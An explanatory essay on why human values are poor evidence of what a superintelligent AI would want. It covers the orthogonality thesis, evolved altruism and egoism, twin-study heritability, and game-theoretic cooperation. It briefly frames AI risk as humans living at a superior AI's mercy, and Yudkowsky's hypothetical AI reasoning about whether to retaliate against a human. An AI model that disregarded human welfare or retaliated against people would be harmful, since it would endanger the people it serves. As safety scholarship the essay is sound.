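# Why human values are a poor guide to what a much more intelligent mind would want

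## What a much more intelligent mind might want, and the argument against judging by ourselves

Philosophers and AI safety researchers have argued for about twenty-five years over what a mind far more intelligent than any human would want. They usually mean an artificial mind, a "superintelligence", though the same question arises for an intelligent species that evolved on another planet. Most people reason from humans, the one kind of intelligent creature they know well, and tend to imagine either a wise benefactor or a selfish ruler.

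People often become gentler as they learn and reflect, which leads some to hope that a mind that had learned and reflected far more would be gentler still. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), sets out and rejects a common version of this argument. In that version, a sufficiently intelligent AI would be conscious, so it would care about pain and pleasure. It would also be clever enough to understand the suffering of others, so it would come to care about them too. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses a scholarly form of the view, in which a superintelligence must have morally adequate goals, for instance because intelligence and the ability to reason about morals depend on each other.

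The fear of a superior AI draws on human history. Gorillas are stronger than humans but live at our mercy, and humans might come to live at the mercy of a superior AI in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem", and *The selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats it as the typical form of the worry. Yudkowsky reported another version in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). People often objected to his hopes for AI by arguing that any superintelligence would maximise its own pleasure and minimise its own pain, because nothing else would be rational.

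### Intelligence and goals

Both pictures fail to separate how capable a mind is from what it wants. Here, *intelligence* means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word in much the same way in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A burglar who times a break-in around the neighbours' habits shows intelligence, and so does the detective who works out where he will break in next.

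A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only because it helps with a further goal. *Orthogonality*, another page on the Yudkowsky and Soares site, illustrates the difference with carpentry. Learning carpentry is an instrumental goal for a person who needs a table, while doing it is a final goal for her neighbour, who learns it because he enjoys the work. Someone who only saw them sawing could not tell which of them had which kind of goal.

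An *altruist* is an agent that has the welfare of others among its final goals, even if it cares about only one other person in this way. Someone who gives blood because she wants a stranger to recover is an altruist, even if she also looks after her own health. An *egoist* is an agent whose only final goal is its own welfare, so it cares about others only as a means to that goal. A nephew who visits his rich aunt every Sunday purely for the inheritance acts on an egoist's motive, however kind he is to her.

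An *impersonal goal* is a final goal that concerns nobody's welfare. A stamp collector has one if he would want the set to be complete even if completing it gave no pleasure to him or anyone else. Humans have such goals alongside many others, but Bostrom gives examples of artificial minds that have no other kind. One counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely. Such a mind is neither an altruist nor an egoist.

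### Why the human answer comes easily

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced the method behind both pictures to the way people predict one another, which is by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works because human brains are so alike, and during human evolution there was no other kind of powerful intelligence to predict. When the other mind works differently, the method still produces an answer, with no sign that anything is wrong.

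His example comes from the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a giant insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked himself whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. He found her attractive and took this to be a property of the woman that any creature would notice. If someone pointed this out, the artist might reply that an advanced alien would come to see that soft skin is nicer than an exoskeleton and would re-engineer its own tastes. That reply repeats the mistake, since an alien that likes exoskeletons has no reason to want the change. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence would think its way to kindness must likewise explain what in its existing mind would make it want to.

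People who know that a mind is unlike their own still tend to imagine it working like theirs. Yudkowsky describes a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. When these subjects retold stories about God, they described a being in one place who did one thing at a time. Another group heard the stories with a superintelligent computer named "Uncomp" in God's role and made the same kind of mistake, though to a lesser degree.

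Barrett and Keil studied powers. The most direct evidence about motives comes from *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), by the British psychologists Myers and Everett. They ran nine studies, four of them pilots, with 3,895 participants in total, and put their plans for each study on record in advance. In the first of the five main studies, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had tested the agent's intelligence and found it extremely high, and others read that it was very low. All were asked to take the finding as correct. They then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the agent to be, from 1 to 7.

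Participants rated the highly intelligent agent as more moral, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI, even though the description of its intelligence didn't mention its morals. The difference in described intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in morality ratings that other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.11), which is conventionally between a medium and a large effect. In the next study, the agent started with very low intelligence and then became superhumanly intelligent, Tom through a pill and OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning. Tom's morality ratings rose by 0.22 of a point, and OmegaAI's rose by 0.89 of a point more than Tom's did.

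But "moral" is ambiguous, and a more intelligent agent might know more about morality without caring more about it. The last three studies therefore separated *moral competence* (knowing moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, justifying a choice) from *moral motivation* (concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair). Myers and Everett also told participants to treat intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has. This is close to the definition above and leaves out motives.

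| Study | Participants | What changed | Effect on expected moral competence | Effect on expected moral motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 353 | Agent of high or low intelligence | Partial eta squared 0.50 | Partial eta squared 0.16 |
| 2b | 362 | Same agent before and after a boost in intelligence | Up 2.41 points of 7 | Up 0.84 points for Tom, and 0.91 more than that for OmegaAI |
| 3 | 365 | Participants stated how far a boost would change the agent | *d* = 1.25 for both agents | *d* = 0.89 for Tom, 0.92 for OmegaAI |

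(*d* is the size of a difference in standard deviations; 0.8 conventionally counts as large.)

Intelligence affected judgments of competence more than judgments of motivation every time, which is reasonable. The effect on motivation is harder to justify. Participants had just read a definition of intelligence that fits a poisoner as well as a doctor, and they still expected the more intelligent agent to care more about others. In the last study, they expected the boost in intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy (*d* = 0.78) and more dangerous (*d* = 0.46). The results on danger were inconsistent, though. In one earlier study intelligence had no effect on how dangerous the AI seemed, and in another it made the AI seem slightly less dangerous.

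The participants were mainly British and rated short written scenarios, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. Koverola and colleagues (2022), whom Myers and Everett cite, found that people instead associated superhuman intelligence from brain technology with immorality. Myers and Everett accept that the more capable of today's AI systems tend to agree better with human moral judgments, which they attribute to developers' safety training. Participants could reasonably have reached their conclusion about OmegaAI by assuming that its makers had taken similar care, but this cannot explain why Tom's pill should make him kinder. The studies show that people readily infer good motives from intelligence alone, but whether they are wrong to do so is a matter for argument.

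### The argument

The argument against inferring a more intelligent mind's values from our own developed in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky treated selfishness as an evolved trait that a designed mind need not share, and in a 2008 chapter he warned more generally against predicting other minds from one's own. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Fox and Shulman concluded that the main routes from intelligence to benevolence are either insufficient or unlikely to arise in an AI without deliberate design. In 2012, Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for general readers in 2025.

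In numbered form, the argument runs:

1. Human minds share an evolved architecture, and this architecture fixes far more about how humans think and feel than intelligence needs.
2. Altruistic and egoistic motives are part of that extra structure.
3. Raising a human's intelligence leaves most of the structure in place.
4. A mind of another origin need not have the structure, and intelligence alone does not supply goals.

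Human values are therefore weak evidence about what a much more intelligent mind with a different origin would want, and such a mind may be neither altruistic nor egoistic.

The extra structure in premise 1 is called *overspecification*, which means having much more fixed structure than a function requires. Human travellers can feel disgust, for example, though planning a journey doesn't require it. Premise 2 treats caring about others and caring about oneself in the same way, as things intelligence doesn't require. Most readers will find this the boldest step, because few people think of disgust as part of intelligence, but many think a fully intelligent being would see the point of kindness, or at least of looking after itself.

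Premise 3 addresses the best evidence for the hopeful picture, which is that some people do grow kinder as they grow wiser. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, again from the Yudkowsky and Soares site, accepts this but calls the pattern a contingent fact about humans. On this account, a woman who already cares about her neighbours and then learns to foresee the effects of her actions will treat them better, but only because she already cared. Comparing her with her younger self, or with a duller neighbour, cannot show what foresight would do in a mind that lacked this concern, because everyone in the comparison has it.

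The argument about other minds depends on humans being a narrow sample of possible minds. Bostrom asks readers to picture the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill in the space of all possible minds. Their personalities seem very different by everyday standards, but in this space they are close neighbours, with brains so similar that an observer might not be able to tell which was whose. A thousand human cases therefore all come from one small region, and adding more reveals little about the rest.

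How far a mind lies outside that region depends on where it came from, which is why premise 4 refers to origin. Bostrom distinguishes several cases. A digital copy of a particular human brain might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them even after becoming far more intelligent, so the argument barely applies to it. An evolved alien species would plausibly care about food, injury and offspring, and a social one might resent freeloaders as humans do. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

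The argument can fail at more than one point. If moral truths exist and any mind that grasps them is moved by them, then intelligence might supply goals, and the second half of premise 4 is false. If an AI acquires human motives along with human language, the first half is still true of possible minds in general but gives little help in predicting that AI. And if evolution anywhere would produce creatures that care for themselves and their kin, human values are a better guide to what aliens would want than to what machines would want.

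That human values are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would want does not mean it would be hostile, or even indifferent to people, because someone might have succeeded in giving it kind goals. The argument only removes the assumption that every mind falls somewhere between saint and tyrant. As *Creating Friendly AI* puts it, "an AI isn't selfish or altruistic; an AI is an AI." Showing that a machine would not be selfish does not show that it would be benevolent. People tend to confuse the two because they picture a human who has overcome selfishness, and such a human still cares about other people's welfare. A machine that only ever wanted more digits of pi would have no selfishness to overcome and no concern for people either.

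## Overspecification and how much of human thinking evolution fixed in advance

The argument's first premise is that human minds share an evolved architecture with far more fixed structure than intelligence needs. A system is *overspecified* for a function when it has fixed structure that a designer could remove or change without harming that function. A grandfather clock with chimes and a moon-phase display is overspecified for telling the time, because it would keep time equally well without them. For humans, the function is general intelligence, and the surplus structure is evolved drives, emotions and biases. "Fixed" means that the structure develops in almost every healthy person and stays in place as the person learns.

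Overspecification is compatible with flexible behaviour. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) distinguished a person's innate psychology, the machinery that develops in everyone, from her manifest psychology, which is what she feels and does. They suppose, for example, that all humans have a mechanism for sexual jealousy. Two women with this mechanism can still behave very differently, because one whose partners never give her cause may never feel jealous, while another who knows that her husband is having an affair may feel jealous for years.

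It also doesn't imply that all values are innate. No child is born wanting to win at chess, but Tooby and Cosmides argue that learning always depends on some mechanism that the learner didn't learn. If girls learn how girls behave by watching their parents, something must already incline them to copy their mothers more than their fathers. The same smell of excrement repels people and attracts dung flies, so the difference lies in the animals.

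Humans can be both overspecified and highly intelligent. The essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* describes human civilisation as able to outsmart almost any competitor it has met. It also attributes human thinking to selection for reproducing in groups, where being likeable sometimes helped more than reasoning well.

Some evolved structure is necessary for intelligence. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, asks how people can solve problems that nobody has met before, given that natural selection responds only to conditions that recur over many generations. His answer is that new problems contain recurring relations. Similar things tend to behave alike, events that have gone together tend to do so again, and causes have effects. On his account, humans have innate, implicit knowledge of these relations, and general intelligence grows out of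 it. A mind with no equivalent could hardly predict or plan anything. So the fact that a trait evolved doesn't show that intelligence could do without it, and premise 1 needs separate support for the claims that humans share the structure and that intelligence doesn't need it.

### Why complex machinery is nearly universal

Genetics supports the first claim. A *complex adaptation* is an evolved trait that depends on many genes working together, such as the female reproductive system, whose womb, hormone receptors and milk glands together require thousands of genes. Sexual reproduction gives each child a random half of each parent's genes, which breaks up any large combination of genes that most of the population lacks.

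Suppose an adaptation works only in people who have all ten of the genes it needs, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. The chance that a given person has all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. In a town of 10,000, about ten people would have the working adaptation, and nearly everyone else would carry useless parts of it.

Those ten people couldn't reliably pass it on. In a simple model where a child takes each gene from one parent or the other at random, the child of one of the ten and an ordinary partner has a 3/4 chance of getting any particular gene, and so a (3/4)^10 chance, or about 1 in 18, of getting all ten. For a grandchild, the chance falls to about 1 in 110. However useful the adaptation is, selection can do little to favour a combination that breaks up so quickly.

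An adaptation that depends on ten genes becomes reliable only when nearly everyone carries each of them. If 90% of people carried each gene, about 35% would have all ten. If 99% carried each gene, about 90% would. Real adaptations may need far more genes. With a hundred genes, each carried by 99% of people, only about 37% would have the full set.

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains that a complex adaptation evolves one gene at a time. A gene that is useful by itself spreads through the population. A second gene that works only alongside the first can then spread too, because almost everyone now has the first. Once later genes depend on both, changing either would do damage, so selection keeps both in place. One reader objected that the second gene can start to spread when only 20% of the population has the first, if it doesn't harm the other 80%. That seems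 right, and it means the steps can overlap, but the finished adaptation still works reliably only in a population where nearly everyone has all the parts.

There are exceptions. Men and women differ in complex ways, but both carry almost all the genes for building either sex, and a genetic switch on the Y chromosome determines which set becomes active. A switch could in principle also activate a different strategy in some people, but everyone would still carry the genes for it. Selection can also preserve a difference when being rare is an advantage, as when predators learn to look for the most common colour of prey. A single gene can make a useful difference, such as the ability to digest milk in adulthood. A few neighbouring genes may also be inherited together for a while, though Tooby and Cosmides report that nobody has observed this in humans for even twenty genes that work together.

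Humans differ from one another mostly in degree. Stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity, but they share one design. Similarly, Tooby and Cosmides suggest, all humans may have the same mechanism for aggression while some have a "shorter fuse" than others. Tooby and Cosmides also cite evidence that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8% between tribes or nations of the same race and only 7% between races. Someone who studies people from a distant society therefore has no reason to expect a different kind of mind, even though the customs will differ.

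The genetic argument gives a biological basis for Bostrom's claim that Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill are close neighbours among possible minds. Bostrom adds that even under a microscope, their brains would show the same layers of cortex, with the same types of neuron and the same neurotransmitters. He concedes in a footnote that differences which look small can greatly affect how a brain works. Similar anatomy therefore doesn't prove similar motives. The genetic argument is better evidence for similar motives because it applies to any mental machinery that needs many genes, including whatever produces the basic human motives.

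### Why intelligence could do without the drives

The genetic argument doesn't show that any of this machinery is surplus, since everyone also has a working memory, which intelligence presumably needs. The case for a surplus depends on what natural selection favours, which is whatever led an animal's ancestors to leave more descendants or to help their relatives do so. Tooby and Cosmides point out that this standard differs from happiness, health or success as people usually understand them.

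Humans don't want descendants above everything else, although natural selection favoured traits that left more of them. People use contraception, and for most of history nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. Yudkowsky explains why in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). An animal that eats sweet fruit in autumn stores fat, survives the winter and mates in spring. No early brain could follow that chain of consequences, so selection favoured animals that found sugar rewarding and only had to learn where the fruit was. The same process produced separate rewards for sex, building nests, winning allies and helping siblings. When human ancestors began to reason far ahead, they used that ability to get more of what they already found rewarding. People still enjoy sugar when it harms them and sex when it can't produce children.

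Yudkowsky then describes a mind without these rewards, whose only final goal is to leave descendants. It eats because it knows that starving would prevent it from having any, and it gives up sweets as soon as it learns that they do more harm than good. If one final goal and good reasoning can replace drives such as hunger and a sweet tooth, then intelligence doesn't require those drives.

But a mind would need a great deal of knowledge to replace these drives with reasoning about how to reproduce. Biologists worked out the main causes of reproductive success only in the last century, and Yudkowsky accepts that a mind relying on such reasoning without that knowledge would fail badly. Hunger got early humans to eat without a science of nutrition. A mind can do without the drives only if it knows enough, as a mind far more intelligent than any human presumably would.

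Tooby and Cosmides argue that a mind with only general-purpose procedures could not behave adaptively at all. As evidence, they cite the AI programs of their day, which needed a lot of built-in knowledge just to move a few blocks around. That evidence is dated, because AI systems now learn most such skills from data. The rest of their case concerns what an animal needs to survive and breed, not what a mind needs to predict and plan.

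### Empathy and the belief in equality

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page of the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess at how understanding other people became connected with feeling for them. Early humans had to work out who was a friend and who was about to betray them, and the easiest way was to imagine being the other person. This pretence was never completely separate from their own feelings, which is why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. They suggest that much of human kindness grew from this accidental connection.

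The shortcut of imagining oneself in another's place works only when the two minds are alike, which is why it misleads people about superintelligence. An AI has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it can't imagine its own stubbed toe. It has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself, much as a vet can learn how a snake will react to a drug without any sense of what the snake feels.

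Yudkowsky and Soares compare the mistake to that of an engineer who knows only biological arms and expects a robot arm to need blood because human arms fail without it. The robot arm runs on electricity instead. They also imagine evolved aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. These aliens might calculate exactly how closely related they were and cooperate on that basis, without ever developing a warmth that could extend to strangers.

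Yudkowsky and Soares's account of early humans is speculative, and they admit that the true history is probably more complicated. Premise 1 depends only on the weaker claim that a mind can predict suffering without sharing it. Why natural selection favoured concern for others is a separate question about the evolution of altruism.

Yudkowsky and Soares trace another part of human morality to culture. Christians believed that all people had equal standing before God because he had made them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this belief helped end slavery. It may also have helped Christianity spread, because Christians who cared about the souls of distant strangers sent missionaries to them. They think the historical record suggests that humans would not have come to believe in moral equality by every route, though they would like to think otherwise. But this is a single history, and many Christians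 defended slavery, so it can't show that the belief in equality needed Christianity.

On this account, human values are more accidental, which helps the argument's conclusion but is a problem for premise 1. If culture produced the belief in equality, evolution didn't fix it in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that culture acted on human brains, so another species would have reacted differently to the same events, and its later history would have diverged further from ours. They therefore reject the suggestion that developers could simply raise an AI like a child. Their reply assumes that specific features of human brains shape what people take from their culture, and researchers disagree about how extensive those features are.

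### Whether genes can encode a value

AI researcher Turner (2022) argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't directly encode most of what people care about. He begins with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will form a concept of a tree during training, but the engineer can't know beforehand where in the network the concept will be or what form it will take. She therefore can't write a program in advance that detects when the AI is thinking about trees and rewards it.

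Turner thinks that the human genome faces the same obstacle. People learn the concept of death, probably in a part of the brain that starts out largely random, so it may not form in the same cells in everyone. Genes therefore can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. The same goes for thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or who has higher status. A circuit that responds to cute faces is possible because signals from the eye arrive along nerves in predictable positions. If Turner is right, genes supply fairly simple rewards and rules of learning, and people build their values from these through experience.

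Turner argues that a built-in circuit could not reliably find the concept of a person by its location in the brain, even if the concept forms in roughly the same place in most people. The brains of people blind from birth develop a very different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on it. He put the chance that the genome can access several interesting kinds of thought at about 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

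A reviewer on the same forum argued that the genome can get around this obstacle. The brain circuits that regulate the body evolved before the cortex, which learns partly by predicting their signals. When someone imagines a dangerous-looking man with a weapon, the old fear circuits become active, so the learned idea is already tied to an evolved response without any gene having to locate it. Turner accepted that something like this probably happens, but he knew of no evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts. Fairness or equality would be a harder test of the argument than an armed man, whom the body can fear directly.

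The evolutionary psychologist Miller (2022) rejected the whole approach in *The heritability of human values*. He accused Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope of reviving the "blank slate", the view that people owe their minds almost entirely to upbringing and culture. He argued that genes build slightly different bodies and brains, and the genes behind the more successful versions spread, so genes never need to locate anything in a finished brain. He added that if Turner's reasoning were sound, no genome could build a spine or a retina either.

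Pope answered in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* that he and Turner had a narrower problem in mind, which is how a built-in circuit can connect to a concept that the brain learns later. This seems a fair reply, because growing a spine doesn't require learning. Miller also explained that researchers in his field first ask what a behaviour evolved to do, and then how it develops. The first question is compatible with Turner's, because people could reliably learn to care about their children, and selection could still be the reason they do.

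### What twin studies can and can't show

Miller's main evidence was *heritability*, the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences between them. Researchers usually estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more closely, the standard method attributes the extra resemblance to genes:

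heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports correlations for cooperativeness, a trait close to altruism, of 0.59 in 423 pairs of identical twins and 0.40 in 408 pairs of fraternal twins. Twice the difference, 0.38, is the estimated heritability. The other 0.21 of the identical twins' correlation is attributed to their shared environment, such as their home. The remaining 0.41 of the variation reflects experiences that only one twin had and measurement error.

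In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, Knafo and Spinath (2011) studied values directly in 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. One of their scales ran from concern for others to concern for one's own success and power, and the other from tradition and security to openness to change.

| What the study measured | Genes | Shared environment | Individual experience and error |
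|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness (Sweden) | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Concern for others against self-enhancement (Germany) | 0.49 | none | 0.51 |
| Tradition and security against openness to change (Germany) | 0.34 | none | 0.66 |

These results are typical. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, based on more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and the family environment usually made little difference. He puts the heritability of the five main personality traits at about 0.40. One of them, agreeableness, includes how much a person values compassion. *Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values and discussed a possible conflict with theories that attribute values to socialisation.

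*The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) found that a score based on gene variants linked to neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, was also associated with differences in what people valued. But DNA studies often find much smaller genetic effects than twin studies do. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* gives the example of behavioural problems, whose estimated heritability is 58% in twin studies but only 6% in studies of the whole genome. The standard twin method assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' surroundings. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike, the method can count the effect of that treatment as genetic.

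Even if the twin figures are accurate, they can't settle the dispute about premise 1, because heritability measures only how much genes explain the differences between people. Tooby and Cosmides point out that the number of legs has a heritability of zero. Almost everyone is born with two, so there are no differences for genes to explain, but genes still cause people to grow two legs. Likewise, if the same genes made every parent love their children, the heritability of parental love would be zero. A high heritability for concern for others shows that genes affect how much of it people have, but it doesn't show how humans come to have any.

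Turner's account would also lead one to expect these figures. If genes affect how rewarding people find company or novelty, they will affect the values those people later learn. Pope said he would have guessed that values are about 50% heritable. Miller objected that if upbringing took over after birth, heritability should fall with age, but it often rises. Another participant in the discussion explained this with the example of a girl whose temperament would make authoritarian ideas appealing. She can't adopt them in a sheltered childhood where she never hears them, but she is likely to come across them as an adult. People take time to find the ways of living that suit their innate rewards. The twin studies are evidence against the view that genes make no difference to values, but neither Turner nor Pope holds that view.

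For a similar reason, the small effect of the family environment doesn't show that culture matters little. A twin study in present-day Sweden compares families in a society where hardly anyone defends slavery, so there is almost no difference of opinion for genes or homes to explain. If a religious movement centuries ago helped produce that agreement, the study wouldn't detect its influence.

### What remains if people learn most of their values

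Suppose Turner is right that genes supply only rewards and rules of learning. The participant who described the authoritarian girl likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and thousands of other things. Nobody has a gene for each of these. Genes affect the senses of taste and beauty, and experience supplies the particular chocolate and river. The participant roughly estimates that describing the innate reward system would take thousands of lines of code, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

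Those thousands of lines would still be specific to humans. Prediction and planning don't require pain, hunger or a liking for company. Human children also grow up in similar conditions, with bodies that can be hurt and adults they depend on for years. Miller recalls Tooby and Cosmides arguing in the 1980s that genes needn't specify what every child is certain to encounter. Children can learn how solid objects behave because solid objects are everywhere. If nearly every child learns to care about certain people in the same dependable way, that concern is fixed in the sense premise 1 requires, even though no gene encodes it.

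A mind with different rewards could learn something different from the same events. Suppose a girl and a machine both watch a boy fall off his bicycle, and the machine is rewarded only for accurate prediction. The girl winces and may run to help. The machine also learns from the accident, and gets better at predicting how boys fall, but nothing in its rewards makes it care about him.

Turner's account makes premise 1 more modest, because evolution fixed less in advance, and in a simpler form, than Miller believes. A comment on *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* suggests a limit on how complicated the innate part can be, since one description of human values fits into a genome of about four gigabytes. This probably makes copying those values look too easy, because a genome produces a person with values only with the help of a living cell, a womb and other people. Quanta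 Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) rejects the idea that the genome is a blueprint or an algorithm.

If Miller is right, giving a machine human values would require reproducing a large collection of evolved mechanisms, whereas on Turner's account a few well-chosen rewards and the right experiences might be enough. Turner's account makes it more plausible that a mind without human genes could acquire human values from human culture.

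## Altruism and egoism as products of natural selection

The argument's second premise is that evolution built both altruistic and egoistic motives into human minds, and that intelligence requires neither. Biologists can explain in some detail when natural selection favours helping others. But they use "altruism" in a technical sense, and a reader who misses this can easily conclude that human kindness is a sham.

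In biology, an act is altruistic if it lowers the actor's *fitness*, roughly the number of offspring it leaves, and raises someone else's. The actor's motives don't matter, and it doesn't need to have any. A worker honeybee that dies after stinging a bear is a biological altruist, though she probably doesn't think about the hive. A father who sits up all night with his sick daughter because he wants her to recover has an altruistic motive, but he isn't a biological altruist, because a child who survives adds to his fitness. A man who pays for a children's hospital purely to win admiration, and has fewer children as a result, is a biological altruist with an egoistic motive.

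"Selfish" is ambiguous in the same way. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that spreads an organism's own genetic information, often at the expense of others. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner, and these killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. This behaviour is selfish in Hendrycks's sense, though a lion can do it without wanting descendants.

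### Helping relatives

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s when selection favours helping a relative. His rule is that a gene for helping spreads if

relatedness × benefit > cost

The benefit is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and the cost is the number the helper gives up. Relatedness is the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of a gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for a full sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin.

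Suppose a rare gene makes a woman have one fewer child so that her sister can raise three more. The child she doesn't have would have had a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene, so her helping removes half a copy on average. Her sister has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene and, if she does, a 1/2 chance of passing it to each child. Each extra niece or nephew therefore has a 1/4 chance of carrying it, and the three together carry 3/4 of a copy on average. Helping adds more copies than it removes, so the gene spreads.

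If she helps a cousin instead, each extra child has only a 1/16 chance of carrying the gene. Three of them would carry less than a fifth of a copy on average, so a gene for this kind of help would die out. The rule gives the same answers, since 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 for the sister, which is more than the 1 child she gives up, and 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 for the cousin, which is less. A cousin would have to gain more than eight children to justify the loss of one.

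Selection can favour helping relatives over strangers, even though nearly everyone carries the genes for any complex adaptation. A gene for helping spreads only if it leaves more copies than its alternatives. Someone who helps strangers at random benefits people with and without the gene equally, and reduces her own reproduction by doing so. Relatedness therefore measures how much more genetically alike two relatives are than two strangers.

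### Helping people who help in return

People also help friends and trading partners who aren't relatives. The standard model of this is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose two hunters can share their meat or keep it, and that one of them receives these payoffs:

| | The other hunter shares | The other hunter keeps his meat |
|---|---|---|
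| He shares | 3 | 0 |
| He keeps his meat | 5 | 1 |

If they meet only once, each does better by keeping his meat, whatever the other does. So both end up with 1, although both could have had 3.

Repeated meetings can change this. Let *d*, the discount factor, be the weight of each round relative to the one before. In an evolutionary model, it can stand for the chance that the two will meet again. Suppose one hunter shares until the other fails to, and then never shares with him again. The other hunter can expect:

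- if he always shares: 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)
- if he stops sharing now: 5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Sharing is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If the hunters have a 90% chance of meeting again after each encounter, sharing is worth 30 in total and cheating is worth 14. If the chance is 20%, sharing is worth 3.75 and cheating is worth 5.25.

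The calculation shows that cooperation can last once it exists, but not that it will begin, because a lone sharer among cheats only loses. If retaliation is permanent, one misunderstanding ends the partnership. Under the milder strategy "tit for tat", a player punishes a cheat only until the cheat cooperates again.

Retaliation deters cheating only if it leaves the cheat worse off. The 1 in the formula is what a cheat gets once his partner stops sharing. If he is strong enough to take 3 from his partner anyway, the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 1, and cheating is better for him than sharing whenever there is any chance that the two won't meet again. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* likewise remarks, citing Robert Axelrod's book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, that reciprocity is stable only between rough equals.

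### How selection produces sincere motives

In principle, a creature could decide whether to help a neighbour without caring about it, by estimating their relatedness and the chance of future meetings. Humans have feelings instead, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* suggests two reasons why friendship lasts through bad times. Life is unpredictable, so someone who drops a friend as soon as the friendship stops being useful may lose an ally he later needs. People also prefer loyal allies and can partly tell who is loyal, which gives an advantage to those whose loyalty is real.

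Natural selection rewards only reproduction, but it can produce people who sincerely care about one another. In *The selfish machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich repeat the biologist Richard Dawkins's warning that genes are "selfish" only metaphorically and can build altruistic individuals. It would be a mistake to infer that a mother who comforts her child secretly wants to spread her genes.

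Selection can also distort beliefs. Yudkowsky imagines four equally able people who want to lead a tribe of hunter-gatherers. One admits that he wants the privileges, one promises to do as well as anyone else, and one lies about being the best. The fourth sincerely wants to serve the tribe and overestimates his own ability. He can make the most attractive promises without lying, so he gains support in a tribe that is good at detecting liars. If such contests helped people to reproduce, selection would favour honest but self-serving mistakes. A mind with a different history has no obvious reason to share the motives and biases that selection produced in humans.

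### Yudkowsky's machine with no self at the centre

Yudkowsky drew that conclusion about AI in 2001, long before large language models, which learn from human writing, came to dominate the field. He was writing about hypothetical machines that would get their goals from their programmers and later improve their own code.

He asks what would happen if someone punched an AI in the nose. When people are punched, their adrenaline rises and they make fists before they have thought about it. A young AI might conclude only that it shouldn't stand in the same place next time. If it knew that humans act for reasons, it might ask whether the punch was necessary and whether it should punch itself from time to time. Hitting back would be a strange idea to it, since injuring a human would not in itself repair its nose. It would see the point only if it understood that people are less likely to hit someone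 who hits back.

An AI could learn this and still have no urge to retaliate. Yudkowsky considers the objection that it would give itself one because instincts are faster than reasoning. People need ready-made reactions because their neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. A processor that performs two billion steps a second can work out each time whether retaliation would help, so a built-in urge would save it perhaps a millisecond. The urge would also sometimes make the AI retaliate when that damaged its other goals, so adding it would serve those goals worse than reasoning through each case.

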